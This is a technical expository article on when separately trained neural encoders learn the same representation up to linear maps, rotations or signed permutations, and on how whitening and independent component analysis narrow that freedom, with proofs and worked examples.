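# When separately trained encoders learn the same representation: agreement up to linear maps, rotations, permutations and signs, and the role of independent component analysis

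## What it means for two encoders to agree up to a transformation

An encoder is a function f that maps an input x, such as an image or a piece of text, to a vector of D numbers. The vector f(x) is the representation of x, and its entries are the coordinates. The encoder is usually a neural network or the first layers of one. A training algorithm adjusts the network's many numerical parameters to minimize a measure of error, the loss, on a set of data. The algorithm starts from random parameters and usually takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. The two resulting encoders can map the same image to vectors that look unrelated when compared coordinate by coordinate.

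Two separately trained encoders may hold the same information even if they give different vectors for the same input. If some simple map h, such as a rotation, turns every vector f′(x) from one run into the vector f(x) from the other, then the encoders differ only in their axes. Identifiability theory concerns when training must produce encoders related in this way, and how large the class of possible maps h is. This matters to anyone who reuses a representation for a new task or interprets its coordinates, since a meaning that disappears on retraining came from the particular run rather than the data.

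### Where the freedom comes from

The simplest case has no nonlinear step. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) considers a network that computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and the hidden vector W₁x is the representation. If a matrix O rotates that vector and the next layer undoes the rotation, the output W₂O⁻¹OW₁x is unchanged. The error depends only on the output, so it is the same for every O, and a single neuron (one coordinate of the hidden vector) could represent any feature. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare representations, gives the same argument for every invertible linear map, since a linear layer that follows directly can undo it. A penalty on large weights, which many training recipes add, narrows this freedom somewhat because stretching the hidden vector changes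 the penalty, although rotating it does not.

Real networks can come close to agreeing up to a rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, at the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The comparison used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a representation from a few active directions. An autoencoder trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's vectors less accurately than always guessing their mean would have. One rotation, fitted on a single batch of data, brought the share of variance explained to within 0.025 of what an autoencoder achieves on its own copy.

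Fewer transformations leave a network's output unchanged when a layer includes a nonlinear step. The ReLU, a common nonlinearity, sets negative coordinates to zero. It acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input changes the result. Brown and colleagues took an image classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, rotated one layer after another at random, froze each rotated layer and retrained the rest. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as it would have if the frozen layers had random weights. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special in this way, and argues that it makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable only when a layer has such a basis.

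But two runs with a privileged basis need not share the same one, because an architecture can rule out most sets of axes and still leave many that work. Brown and colleagues also paired the neurons of two runs under the best possible reordering. The correlation between paired neurons stayed nearly constant as they widened the network up to 32-fold, and for all but the narrowest networks it was lower than the correlation between paired neurons in two untrained networks.

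### From parameters to functions

Statisticians had a term for this kind of question, identifiability, long before neural networks. George Casella and Roger Berger's textbook defines a parameter θ as identifiable if distinct values of θ give distinct probability distributions. The mean and variance of a normal distribution are identifiable. If two numbers a and b enter a model only through their sum, they are not identifiable, because pairs such as (1, 4) and (2, 3) give the same distribution and no amount of data can separate them. The definition covers what could be determined from unlimited data and doesn't address how much data one needs.

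Neural networks with different parameters can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) therefore compares the learned functions instead of their parameters, and requires them to agree only up to a linear map. The paper gives the example of two word-embedding models, trained on the same text, that produce two-dimensional vectors. The two sets of points look different, but a single fitted matrix maps one set onto the other.

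Many networks are not probability models, so one more change is necessary. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) fixes a data distribution and considers all parameter settings that minimise the expected loss over it. Let f and f′ be the encoders from any two of these settings, and let H be a class of maps from D-dimensional space to itself. The representation is identifiable up to H if, for every such pair, some h in H gives f(x) = h(f′(x)) for almost every input x. H has to be a group, meaning that the inverse of any map in H and the composition of any two maps in H are also in H. Without inverses, f could agree with f′ while f′ did not agree with f. The definition compares perfect minimisers on unlimited data, so a theorem of this form describes a limit that real training runs only approach.

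### Three nested classes of maps

An invertible linear map has the form h(z) = Az, where A is a D×D matrix with an inverse. Almost any choice of A's D² entries gives an invertible matrix, so the map has D² free parameters.

An orthogonal map also satisfies AᵀA = I, so the columns of A have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The length conditions give D equations and the perpendicularity conditions give D(D−1)/2 more, which leaves D² − D − D(D−1)/2 = D(D−1)/2 free parameters, one for each pair of axes. Such a map is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Adding a shift gives a rigid map, but subtracting the mean from each representation removes the shift.

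A signed permutation reorders the coordinates and may flip the signs of some of them. Its matrix has exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column, and that entry is 1 or −1. In D dimensions, there are D! orderings and 2^D sign patterns, so there are 2^D·D! signed permutations, with no continuous parameters left to choose.

| Class of maps | Freedom left | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
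| Invertible linear | D² numbers | 4 | 9 | 262,144 |
| Orthogonal | D(D−1)/2 numbers | 1 | 3 | 130,816 |
| Signed permutation | 2^D·D! choices | 8 | 48 | more than 10^1320 |

The last column uses the width of the Pythia-70m vectors. Restricting linear maps to orthogonal ones roughly halves the number of free parameters, and restricting them further to signed permutations leaves only a finite set of maps. That set is very large, but it can be searched quickly because a signed permutation pairs each coordinate of one encoder with exactly one coordinate of the other. Nelson and colleagues find these pairs with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing. Under certain conditions on the data, whitening (a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variance 1) reduces the possible difference between encoders from a linear map to an orthogonal one, and independent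 component analysis, or ICA (a search for axes along which the coordinates are as independent as possible), reduces it further to a signed permutation.

For example, pictures of a white square might differ only in the square's horizontal position p and its size s, both measured from a reference picture. If one training run gives the representation (p, s), then the four pictures at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) form a rectangle.

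Suppose another run gives (p + s, s), which is an invertible linear map of the first representation. The four points move to (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1), which form a parallelogram. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, so if a line separated two groups of pictures before, some line still separates them. Angles and distances change. The right angle at the origin becomes 45 degrees. The picture that began at (0, 1) was the farthest of the other three from the picture at (2, 0) and is now tied for the nearest, so any statement about which pictures the encoder treats as similar holds for one run only.

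Rotating the original rectangle by 45 degrees gives ((p − s)/√2, (p + s)/√2). The rotation preserves every distance, angle and nearest neighbour, but the first coordinate no longer determines p or s by itself. For example, it equals 0.71 both for the picture with p = 2 and s = 1 and for the one with p = 1 and s = 0. Another training run might end at a rotation of 10 degrees or 200, and each angle mixes p and s differently.

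A signed permutation such as (−s, p) keeps size and position in separate coordinates. The first coordinate is size with its sign reversed and the second is position, so anyone who knows the order and the signs can carry the labels over from one run to the other. We can expect the interpretation of a single coordinate to hold in another run only when the encoders agree this closely.

You can't tell from a representation's accuracy whether its axes have moved. *Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated a layer of an image network to test whether single units would still match human concepts, and each rotated layer kept exactly the discriminative power of the original. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with an electrical circuit that has a temperature T, a resistance R, a current I and a voltage V. If an encoder returns (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V),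 each entry can be read as one quantity. Multiplying this output by a general invertible matrix preserves all the information but makes every entry a mixture of all four quantities.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the largest class of maps that leaves them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves the rank and span of a set of centred vectors. Rotations preserve cosines and nearest neighbours, even when combined with a uniform rescaling, but only rigid maps preserve lengths and distances. Only signed permutations preserve a sparsity penalty that treats each coordinate separately. If one has to allow for a larger class of maps, one can attribute fewer quantities to the representation itself.

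Nobody should expect the order and signs of the coordinates to be settled as well, because the data and the loss are the same under every choice. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an object's horizontal position, which an encoder could record from left to right or from right to left, with no good reason to prefer either. There is also no reason for position to come before size. An analyst can impose a convention afterwards, such as sorting the coordinates by some statistic. Scale is arbitrary in the same way, so Joshi and colleagues let each factor be recovered in any units. Setting every coordinate's variance to 1 fixes the scale except for its sign.

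### Reproducible and true

Trained networks never agree exactly, so Nelson and colleagues add a tolerance. A representation is statistically ε-near-identifiable up to H if, for any two minimisers with encoders f and f′, some h in H satisfies

‖f − h ∘ f′‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the largest distance between f(x) and h(f′(x)) over all inputs, apart from a set of probability zero, and setting ε = 0 gives the exact definition. Bounding the largest distance is stricter than bounding the average distance, which experiments usually report and which can be small even when the distance is large for a few inputs. Halving every vector in the representation also halves ε, so Nelson and colleagues divide the error by the diameter of the representation in their measurements.

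The definition does not guarantee a small ε for any given class of transformations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports experiments in which five copies of each of several autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) learned the same images from different random starts. No single invariance, including angle preservation, unified their representations. This result is in tension with McCann's rotations, though the architectures and data differ, and it is a reason to prove or measure which class applies to each kind of model.

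Up to this point the comparison has been between one run and another. Structural identifiability compares a run with the world. Suppose that true factors u generated the data, like the position and size of the square, and that each input x determines its factors u(x). The model identifies u up to H with error ε if, for every minimiser, some h in H satisfies

‖h ∘ f − u‖ ≤ ε.

Nelson and colleagues trace this idea to econometrics, where Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution. Much of the literature, including Joshi and colleagues, calls this simply "identifiability", so readers have to check which claim a theorem makes.

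Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If two encoders each lie within δ of u after their own rotations, then by the triangle inequality some rotation brings the first within 2δ of the second. For general linear maps, the bound also has a factor C for how far the maps can stretch a vector, and it is uninformative unless C is limited.

The converse fails, and Nelson and colleagues show why with an old problem from statistics, regression with the wrong model. The data follow y = g(x) + noise, where g is curved, but the analyst fits a straight line by least squares. Take g(x) = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given enough data, every analyst arrives at the line y = x − 1/6, so the result is statistically identifiable with ε = 0. But the line differs from g at all but two values of x, and the error is largest at the two ends, where it reaches 1/6. *High-Dimensional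 Statistics* (2023) notes that someone who does not know the correct model cannot consistently estimate the true function, even with infinitely many observations.

The analysts have found the best linear approximation to g, which depends on where the x values fall, as both *Models as Approximations I* (2014) and *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) stress. If x is spread between 1 and 2 instead, the slope rises from 1 to 3. If x is spread between −1 and 1, the best line is flat, at y = 1/3, and everyone who repeats the study will find no linear effect of x on y, although x determines y apart from the noise. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns that, for this reason, the best linear approximation can be a bad one.

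An encoder can also learn the same representation on every run, up to a simple map, without recovering the process that generated its data. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image but cannot do so perfectly.

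## Whitening leaves only a rotation undetermined

### The rotation problem in factor analysis

Psychologists encountered the problem of undetermined rotations in the 1930s, when they tried to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. Factor analysis, which Louis Leon Thurstone extended to several abilities, models each score as a weighted sum of unobserved variables, called factors, plus noise. Suppose exam results depend on two uncorrelated factors, verbal ability v and mathematical ability m, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A student's score on a question is then av + bm plus noise, where the weights a and b depend on the question.

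Another analyst could describe the same exam with a general ability g = (v + m)/√2 and a leaning towards words t = (v − m)/√2. These factors are also uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score becomes

((a + b)/√2) g + ((a − b)/√2) t + noise,

which is the same number as before. The means and covariances of the scores therefore fit both descriptions equally well, however many students sit the exam. They also fit every other rotation of v and m.

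Thurstone wanted each factor to stand for a "scientifically meaningful category", as Rohe and Zeng recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020). Charles Spearman was among those who objected to rotating factors to find such categories. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. The statistician Cosma Shalizi later asked of such factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Analysts mostly chose a rotation by convention. The most popular convention is Varimax, published by Henry Kaiser in 1958, which maximizes the variance of the squared entries in each column of a table of factor values or weights. Each column then tends to have a few large entries and many near zero, which makes it easier to name.

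Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain the problem by counting. If n factors produce n observed variables without noise, there are n² unknown weights. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has only n(n+1)/2 distinct entries. The shortfall is n(n−1)/2, the number of free parameters in an n-dimensional rotation.

Factor analysis still has this difficulty. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) calls rotation the primary source of non-identification. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) begins by requiring the hidden variables to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and leaves the choice of rotation to methods such as Varimax. The same requirement is useful for comparing encoders, because it leaves only a rotation undetermined.

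### From a linear map to an orthogonal one

We subtract the mean of each coordinate from an encoder's output, so that the representation f(x) has mean zero. Its D × D covariance matrix is Σ = E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ], where E is the average over the data distribution. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j, so the variances lie on the diagonal. Σ always has D perpendicular eigenvectors. The components of f(x) along these directions are uncorrelated, and their variances are the eigenvalues of Σ.

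Whitening multiplies the representation by a matrix W chosen so that the result has covariance WΣWᵀ = I, the identity matrix. One choice is Σ^(−1/2), the symmetric inverse square root of Σ, which divides the data along each eigenvector of Σ by the square root of its eigenvalue. A cloud of points that was long in some directions and thin in others becomes equally wide in all of them. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also give every coordinate variance 1, but it would leave the coordinates correlated.

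Now suppose that a second encoder f′, with mean zero and covariance Σ′, agrees with the first up to an invertible linear map, f = Af′. Then the covariances satisfy

Σ = E[Af′f′ᵀAᵀ] = AΣ′Aᵀ.

Write z = Σ^(−1/2)f and z′ = Σ′^(−1/2)f′ for the whitened representations. Since f′ = Σ′^(1/2)z′, substituting gives

z = Σ^(−1/2)Af′ = Σ^(−1/2)AΣ′^(1/2)z′.

So z = Uz′ with U = Σ^(−1/2)AΣ′^(1/2), and four steps show that U is orthogonal.

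| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| UUᵀ = Σ^(−1/2) A Σ′^(1/2) Σ′^(1/2) Aᵀ Σ^(−1/2) | Both square roots are symmetric |
| = Σ^(−1/2) A Σ′ Aᵀ Σ^(−1/2) | Σ′^(1/2) times itself is Σ′ |
| = Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2) | AΣ′Aᵀ = Σ |
| = I | The two inverse square roots cancel Σ |

We can also see this without algebra. Both whitened clouds have variance 1 in every direction, so a linear map from one to the other can't stretch or squeeze any direction without changing that variance. The only linear maps that do neither are rotations and reflections. Nelson and colleagues prove this as a lemma, which is the first half of their argument that ICA can bring two encoders into agreement.

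An orthogonal map preserves distances and angles, so after whitening the two encoders give the same similarities between inputs. Without whitening, the similarities can differ. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then applied an invertible linear map to its hidden layer and put the inverse map into the next layer, which left the predictions unchanged. Cain listed each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after the change. On average, only 72% of the images that appeared in either list appeared in both, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave almost the same figure. The derivation above implies that the lists would have matched exactly if Cain had first centred and whitened both versions of the hidden layer on the same images.

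### A worked example

In the example of the white square, let p and s now be the square's position and size, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose they are uncorrelated. One run gives f′ = (p, s), which is already white, and another gives f = (2p + s, s). The matrix A then has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Since Σ′ = I, the covariance of f is Σ = AAᵀ, with rows (5, 1) and (1, 1).

The symmetric square root of Σ is 1/√10 times the matrix with rows (7, 1) and (1, 3), which can be checked by squaring it. Its inverse, Σ^(−1/2), is 1/(2√10) times the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 7). Multiplying this by A gives U, which is 1/√10 times the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 3). Each row of U has length 1, because 3² + 1² = 10, and the rows are perpendicular, because 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0. U is a clockwise rotation by about 18.4 degrees, the angle whose cosine is 3/√10.

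The first encoder places two pictures at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both at distance 1 from the origin and at a right angle to each other. The second encoder places the same two pictures at (2, 0) and (1, 1), at distances 2 and 1.41 and an angle of 45 degrees. Whitening moves the second encoder's vectors to about (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). This restores the lengths of 1 and the right angle, but each coordinate still mixes position and size.

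### Many ways to whiten

The requirement WΣWᵀ = I doesn't determine W. If W satisfies it, so does QW for any orthogonal Q, because rotating whitened data leaves its covariance equal to the identity. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that every whitening matrix has the form QΣ^(−1/2) for some orthogonal Q. Among the standard choices they compare, the symmetric version, Q = I, keeps the whitened data as close as possible to the original in mean squared distance. The principal-component version rotates the data so that the eigenvectors of Σ become the axes, then rescales each axis. A third version obtains W from the Cholesky factorization, which writes Σ^(−1) as a product of two triangular matrices.

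In the example, the symmetric version leaves f rotated 18.4 degrees clockwise from f′. The principal-component version leaves it rotated by 31.7 degrees, up to sign flips, because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. The Cholesky version leaves no rotation and returns (p, s) exactly, but only by luck. A has only zeros below its diagonal and positive numbers on it, so the Cholesky whitening matrix happens to be the inverse of A, which nobody who sees only f could know. The angle left after whitening depends partly on the analyst's choice of W, so it isn't a measure of how far apart two encoders are.

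The result holds for any choice of whitening matrix. If we whiten f with QΣ^(−1/2) and f′ with Q′Σ′^(−1/2), the map between the whitened representations is QUQ′ᵀ, which is orthogonal because it is a product of orthogonal matrices. The choice also does not restrict a later search for better axes, as long as that search covers every rotation.

ICA algorithms usually begin with whitening for this reason. Arvila, Nordhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Independent vector analysis*, describe the same step for data that are a linear mixture of independent sources with variance 1. They explain that once the data are white, some orthogonal matrix recovers the sources. This follows from the derivation above, with the sources in place of f′.

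If A is orthogonal and no two eigenvalues are equal, the principal-component version of whitening also determines the rotation. The eigenvectors then rotate with the data, so both runs get the same coordinates up to signs. This fails for a general A, because A changes which directions have the most variance. In the example, the direction of greatest variance in f corresponds to about 1.95p + 1.20s, but f′ has the same variance in every direction, so it has no first principal component to match.

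### What the result requires

The derivation requires both covariance matrices to exist, so every coordinate must have finite variance, and to have full rank, so no direction can have zero variance. A neuron with constant output violates the full-rank condition, as does a coordinate that is an exact linear combination of others, and whitening would then divide by zero. If the representations vary in only r of the D dimensions, the same argument applies in r dimensions after the constant directions are dropped. Too few inputs cause the same failure, because a covariance matrix estimated from N inputs has rank at most N − 1. Whitening 768 coordinates therefore takes at least 769 inputs, and many more for a stable estimate.

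Both covariances must also come from the same data distribution, because the step Σ = AΣ′Aᵀ requires averages over the same inputs. Suppose two encoders are identical, but one analyst computes the covariance on pictures where the position has standard deviation 1 and another on pictures where it has standard deviation 2. Their whitened position coordinates then differ by a factor of 2, which is a stretch, not a rotation. The result holds exactly even when the covariances are estimated from a finite sample, provided both use the same inputs.

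The linear relation f = Af′ is an assumption here, and whitening cannot create it. Two encoders with nothing in common also have covariance I after whitening, so matching covariances are not evidence that they agree.

### The cost of equal variances

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. It shrinks a direction with variance 25 by a factor of 5 and enlarges one with variance 0.0001 by a factor of 100. If the second direction holds mostly noise, that noise ends up with as much variance as the strongest signal. Real encoders satisfy f = Af′ only approximately, so whitening before comparing runs magnifies any mismatch in the low-variance directions. The error bound that Nelson and colleagues prove for this approximate case therefore grows as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

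Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, used 5,000 photographs to measure the effect in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. Its representation has 768 coordinates but an effective rank of 95, meaning roughly that 95 directions carry most of the variation. Those directions supplied about two-thirds of the squared length of a typical vector before whitening and 95/768, or 12%, afterwards. The other 673 directions, which supplied the rest, were not pure noise, since the whitened length still ranked images well by how unusual they were.

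Equal variances can even help a linear classifier fitted to a representation. The usual penalty on large weights favors high-variance directions, because they need smaller weights, and these directions can be misleading. In one simulation in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), a high-variance feature matched the correct label for 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only half of the test examples. Without whitening, the classifier relied heavily on that feature and failed on the test examples where the feature didn't match the label. With whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples. But Holstege and colleagues warn that when the estimated covariance matrix is nearly singular, whitening greatly inflates coordinates that carry little information,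 and they adjust the eigenvalues to limit this.

Other adjustments are simpler. *White Aggregation and Restoration for Few-shot 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2025) raises all eigenvalues below a threshold to that threshold, so that whitening doesn't amplify what is probably noise. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a paper on code search, adds a small constant to every eigenvalue.

These remedies weaken the guarantee that only a rotation remains. Suppose a one-dimensional f′ has variance 0.01 and f = 10f′ has variance 1. Exact whitening makes them identical. If one first adds 0.01 to each variance, the results have standard deviations of 0.71 and 0.995, so a difference in scale remains. Discarding the directions with the least variance can also cause a mismatch, because A can give a direction low variance in one encoder and high variance in the other. All three adjustments keep the remaining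 map orthogonal if A was already orthogonal, so they distort the comparison least when the two encoders already agree up to nearly a rotation.

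## Why independent, non-Gaussian components fix the rotation (1953 to 1994)

Whitening uses only variances and covariances, and rotating whitened data doesn't change them, so identifying one rotation requires some other property of the data. ICA uses statistical independence, which determines the rotation for every distribution except the Gaussian.

### The linear model

ICA starts from a model in which an observed vector x is a linear mixture of D unobserved components,

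x = As.

The components s₁, …, s_D are statistically independent, the mixing matrix A is invertible, and the analyst knows neither A nor s. In the usual example, two loudspeakers in a room play different pieces of music, and two microphones each record a weighted sum of both. The task is to recover the pieces without knowing the weights. When the analyst applies the method to an encoder, the observed vector x is the encoder's representation, not its input.

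The order, signs and scale of the components are arbitrary, like those of an encoder's coordinates, because we can change them and keep x the same by changing the columns of A to match. By convention every component has mean 0 and variance 1, so A is orthogonal whenever x is white.

In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) contrasted ICA with principal component analysis, which imposes independence only "up to the second order", meaning it makes the components uncorrelated.

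### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two variables with mean 0 are uncorrelated if their product averages to 0. They are independent if the value of one gives no information about the other. Every function of the first is then uncorrelated with every function of the second.

In the example of the white square, let s₁ be the position and s₂ the size, and suppose that each is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. A rotation by 45 degrees gives y₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, and the four equally likely pictures move to (0, √2), (√2, 0), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2). In each picture one of the coordinates is 0, so the product y₁y₂ is always 0 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Both have variance 1. But they are not independent, because y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ is not.

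The original and rotated coordinates are both white. Only the original coordinates and their rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which reorder the coordinates and change signs, pass a test for independence. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe this as the advantage of requiring independence, the stronger condition, because it removes the rotational freedom that principal component analysis leaves.

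### The Gaussian exception

Now suppose that the components are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is the product of D bell curves,

(2π)^(−D/2) exp(−(s₁² + … + s_D²)/2).

The sum of squares in the exponent is the squared length of s, which no rotation Q changes. The rotated vector Qs therefore has the same distribution as s, so its coordinates are also independent. Since As = (AQᵀ)(Qs), the matrix A with components s produces the same data as the matrix AQᵀ with components Qs, and no method can determine which pair is correct, however much data it has. This is the rotation problem that Anderson and Rubin described for Gaussian factors. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that the Gaussian exception is genuine and doesn't come from a weakness in the proofs.

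### The Darmois–Skitovich theorem

The Gaussian turns out to be the only exception. The key result came from Georges Darmois, in a 1953 paper that dealt in particular with linear factor analysis, and from V. P. Skitovich, who announced it in the same year and published the full article in 1954. It concerns two weighted sums of the same independent variables,

L₁ = α₁s₁ + … + α_Ds_D and L₂ = β₁s₁ + … + β_Ds_D.

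If L₁ and L₂ are independent, then every s_j that appears in both sums (α_j ≠ 0 and β_j ≠ 0) is Gaussian. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (2023) states the contrapositive, that two sums that share a non-Gaussian variable are dependent. Two sums that share only Gaussian variables can be independent, although most people would expect any shared variable to make them dependent.

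Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, observe that much of ICA theory is based on this theorem but that its derivation receives little attention in the literature. For two variables with finite variance, the derivation takes only a little calculus.

It uses the characteristic function of each variable, φ_j(t) = E[exp(its_j)], where i is the square root of −1. This function determines the distribution of s_j, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. Let ψ_j be the logarithm of φ_j, which exists near t = 0 because φ_j(0) = 1. If L₁ and L₂ are independent, the average of exp(i(uL₁ + vL₂)) is a function of u times a function of v. In terms of s₁ and s₂, the exponent contains

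uL₁ + vL₂ = (α₁u + β₁v)s₁ + (α₂u + β₂v)s₂,

and since s₁ and s₂ are independent too, taking logarithms gives

ψ₁(α₁u + β₁v) + ψ₂(α₂u + β₂v) = (a function of u) + (a function of v).

Differentiating once with respect to u and once with respect to v removes the right-hand side:

α₁β₁ψ₁″(α₁u + β₁v) + α₂β₂ψ₂″(α₂u + β₂v) = 0.

L₁ and L₂ cannot be multiples of each other, since they are independent and not constant. We can therefore vary α₁u + β₁v while holding α₂u + β₂v fixed. The second term then doesn't change, so the first can't either. If α₁β₁ ≠ 0, then ψ₁″ is constant near 0, so ψ₁ is a quadratic polynomial there, as it is for a Gaussian. The derivatives of φ₁ at 0 give all the moments of s₁, and only a Gaussian has those moments, so s₁ is Gaussian. The same argument applies to s₂.

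In words, independence requires all terms that involve both u and v to cancel. Squares can do this. If c² + d² = 1, then

(cu − dv)² + (du + cv)² = u² + v²,

because the terms −2cduv and 2cduv cancel. The logarithm for a standard Gaussian is −t²/2, a pure square, so rotated Gaussians stay independent. Any other distribution leaves some mixed terms behind.

The general theorem covers any number of variables and doesn't assume finite variance, so the functions may not be differentiable. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, and Forré therefore use differences instead of derivatives. They shift u and v together so that the argument of one ψ_j stays the same, then subtract the original equation, which removes that term. Repeating this isolates a single function and shows that it is a polynomial. This argument allows the polynomial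 to have a high degree, but Józef Marcinkiewicz proved in 1939 that the exponential of a polynomial can be a characteristic function only if the degree is at most 2, in which case the distribution is Gaussian.

### Comon's theorem and its proof

Comon turned this property of the Gaussian into a result about recovering components. In the form that Forré proves, the theorem supposes that the same data have two descriptions,

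x = As = A′s′,

where both matrices are invertible and the components within each of s and s′ are independent and not constant. If at most one component of s is Gaussian, then A′ is the same as A except for the order and scale of its columns. If all components have variance 1, the scale factors are 1 or −1. Nothing needs to be assumed about how many components of s′ are Gaussian, because the proof shows that the number is the same in both descriptions.

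Here is the proof for two components with finite variance. First rescale all the components to variance 1 and subtract their means. Then s′ = Us, where U = A′⁻¹A. Both s and s′ are white, so U is orthogonal by the same argument that applied to two whitened encoders. In two dimensions, every orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly followed by a sign change in the second coordinate, so

s′₁ = cs₁ − ds₂ and s′₂ = ±(ds₁ + cs₂), with c² + d² = 1.

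Suppose neither c nor d is 0. Then s₁ and s₂ both appear in both sums. The two sums are independent, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem s₁ and s₂ are both Gaussian. This contradicts the assumption that at most one of them is Gaussian, so either c or d must be 0. If d = 0, then c is 1 or −1, and s′ equals s up to signs. If c = 0, then s′ equals s with its components swapped, again up to signs. Undoing the rescaling turns the signs into arbitrary nonzero factors, which completes the proof.

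This is why the result allows one Gaussian component. In two dimensions, a rotation that mixes one component into the other also mixes the second into the first, so both would have to be Gaussian. The same holds in D dimensions. Suppose column j of U has nonzero entries in rows i and k. These rows are perpendicular, so the products of their entries add up to 0. The product in column j isn't 0, so at least one other column, m, must also have nonzero entries in both rows. Then s_j and s_m both appear in s′_i and in s′_k, so both are Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that at most one component is. Every column of U therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, and U is a signed permutation.

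This argument uses only two coordinates of s′ at a time, so Garrote-López and Stephenson can state the theorem for coordinates that are only pairwise independent. Pairwise independence is usually weaker than mutual independence. For example, two fair coin tosses and a record of whether they match are pairwise independent, but any two of them determine the third. For an orthogonal mixture of independent components with at most one Gaussian, pairwise independence implies mutual independence.

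Forré's version also covers components with infinite variance, where whitening is impossible and U might not be orthogonal. A single Gaussian component then needs a separate argument. For example, if s₂ is Gaussian, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem doesn't exclude s′₁ = s₁ + bs₂ and s′₂ = s₂, because the only shared variable is Gaussian. When the variances are finite, the covariance of s′₁ and s′₂ is b times the variance of s₂, so b must be 0 for them to be independent. *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization* (2026), a paper on inferring causes from genetic data, uses this argument. Forré proves the same result from the characteristic functions, which exist even when the variances don't.

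The theorem applies to two encoders whose whitened representations satisfy z = Uz′. Suppose some rotation V makes the coordinates of z independent, with at most one of them Gaussian. Then the rotation VU does the same for z′. An analysis of z′ alone may find a different rotation V′ that gives independent coordinates, but by Comon's theorem V′z′ and Vz can differ only by a signed permutation. The two representations can therefore be analyzed separately, without knowing what the coordinates stand for. The argument requires exactly independent coordinates to exist, which is a strong assumption about a trained network.

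### Several Gaussian components

If K of the D components are Gaussian and K is at least 2, we can still recover the non-Gaussian ones. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, each column of U that belongs to a non-Gaussian component has only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because the column has length 1. The row containing that entry also has length 1, so its other entries are 0 and that coordinate contains no Gaussian component. After we remove these rows and columns, a K × K orthogonal matrix remains. It can be any orthogonal matrix, because applying one to K independent standard Gaussians leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

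The remaining rotation therefore has K(K−1)/2 free parameters instead of D(D−1)/2. For a representation with 512 coordinates, 12 of them Gaussian, that is 66 parameters instead of 130,816. The other 500 coordinates match from one run to the next up to order and sign. The Gaussian components span the same 12-dimensional space in each run, but the axes within that space may differ.

Gaussian noise causes a milder problem. Suppose x = As + e, where e is Gaussian noise, possibly correlated across coordinates, and every component of s is non-Gaussian. Forré proves that the columns of A are still determined up to order and scale. The distributions of the components are less certain. For example, a component that takes the values −1 and 1 plus a little Gaussian noise is still non-Gaussian, and the data don't show whether that noise belongs to the component or to e. Forré removes this ambiguity with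 the stronger assumption that no component is the sum of another variable and independent Gaussian noise. Any bounded variable satisfies this assumption.

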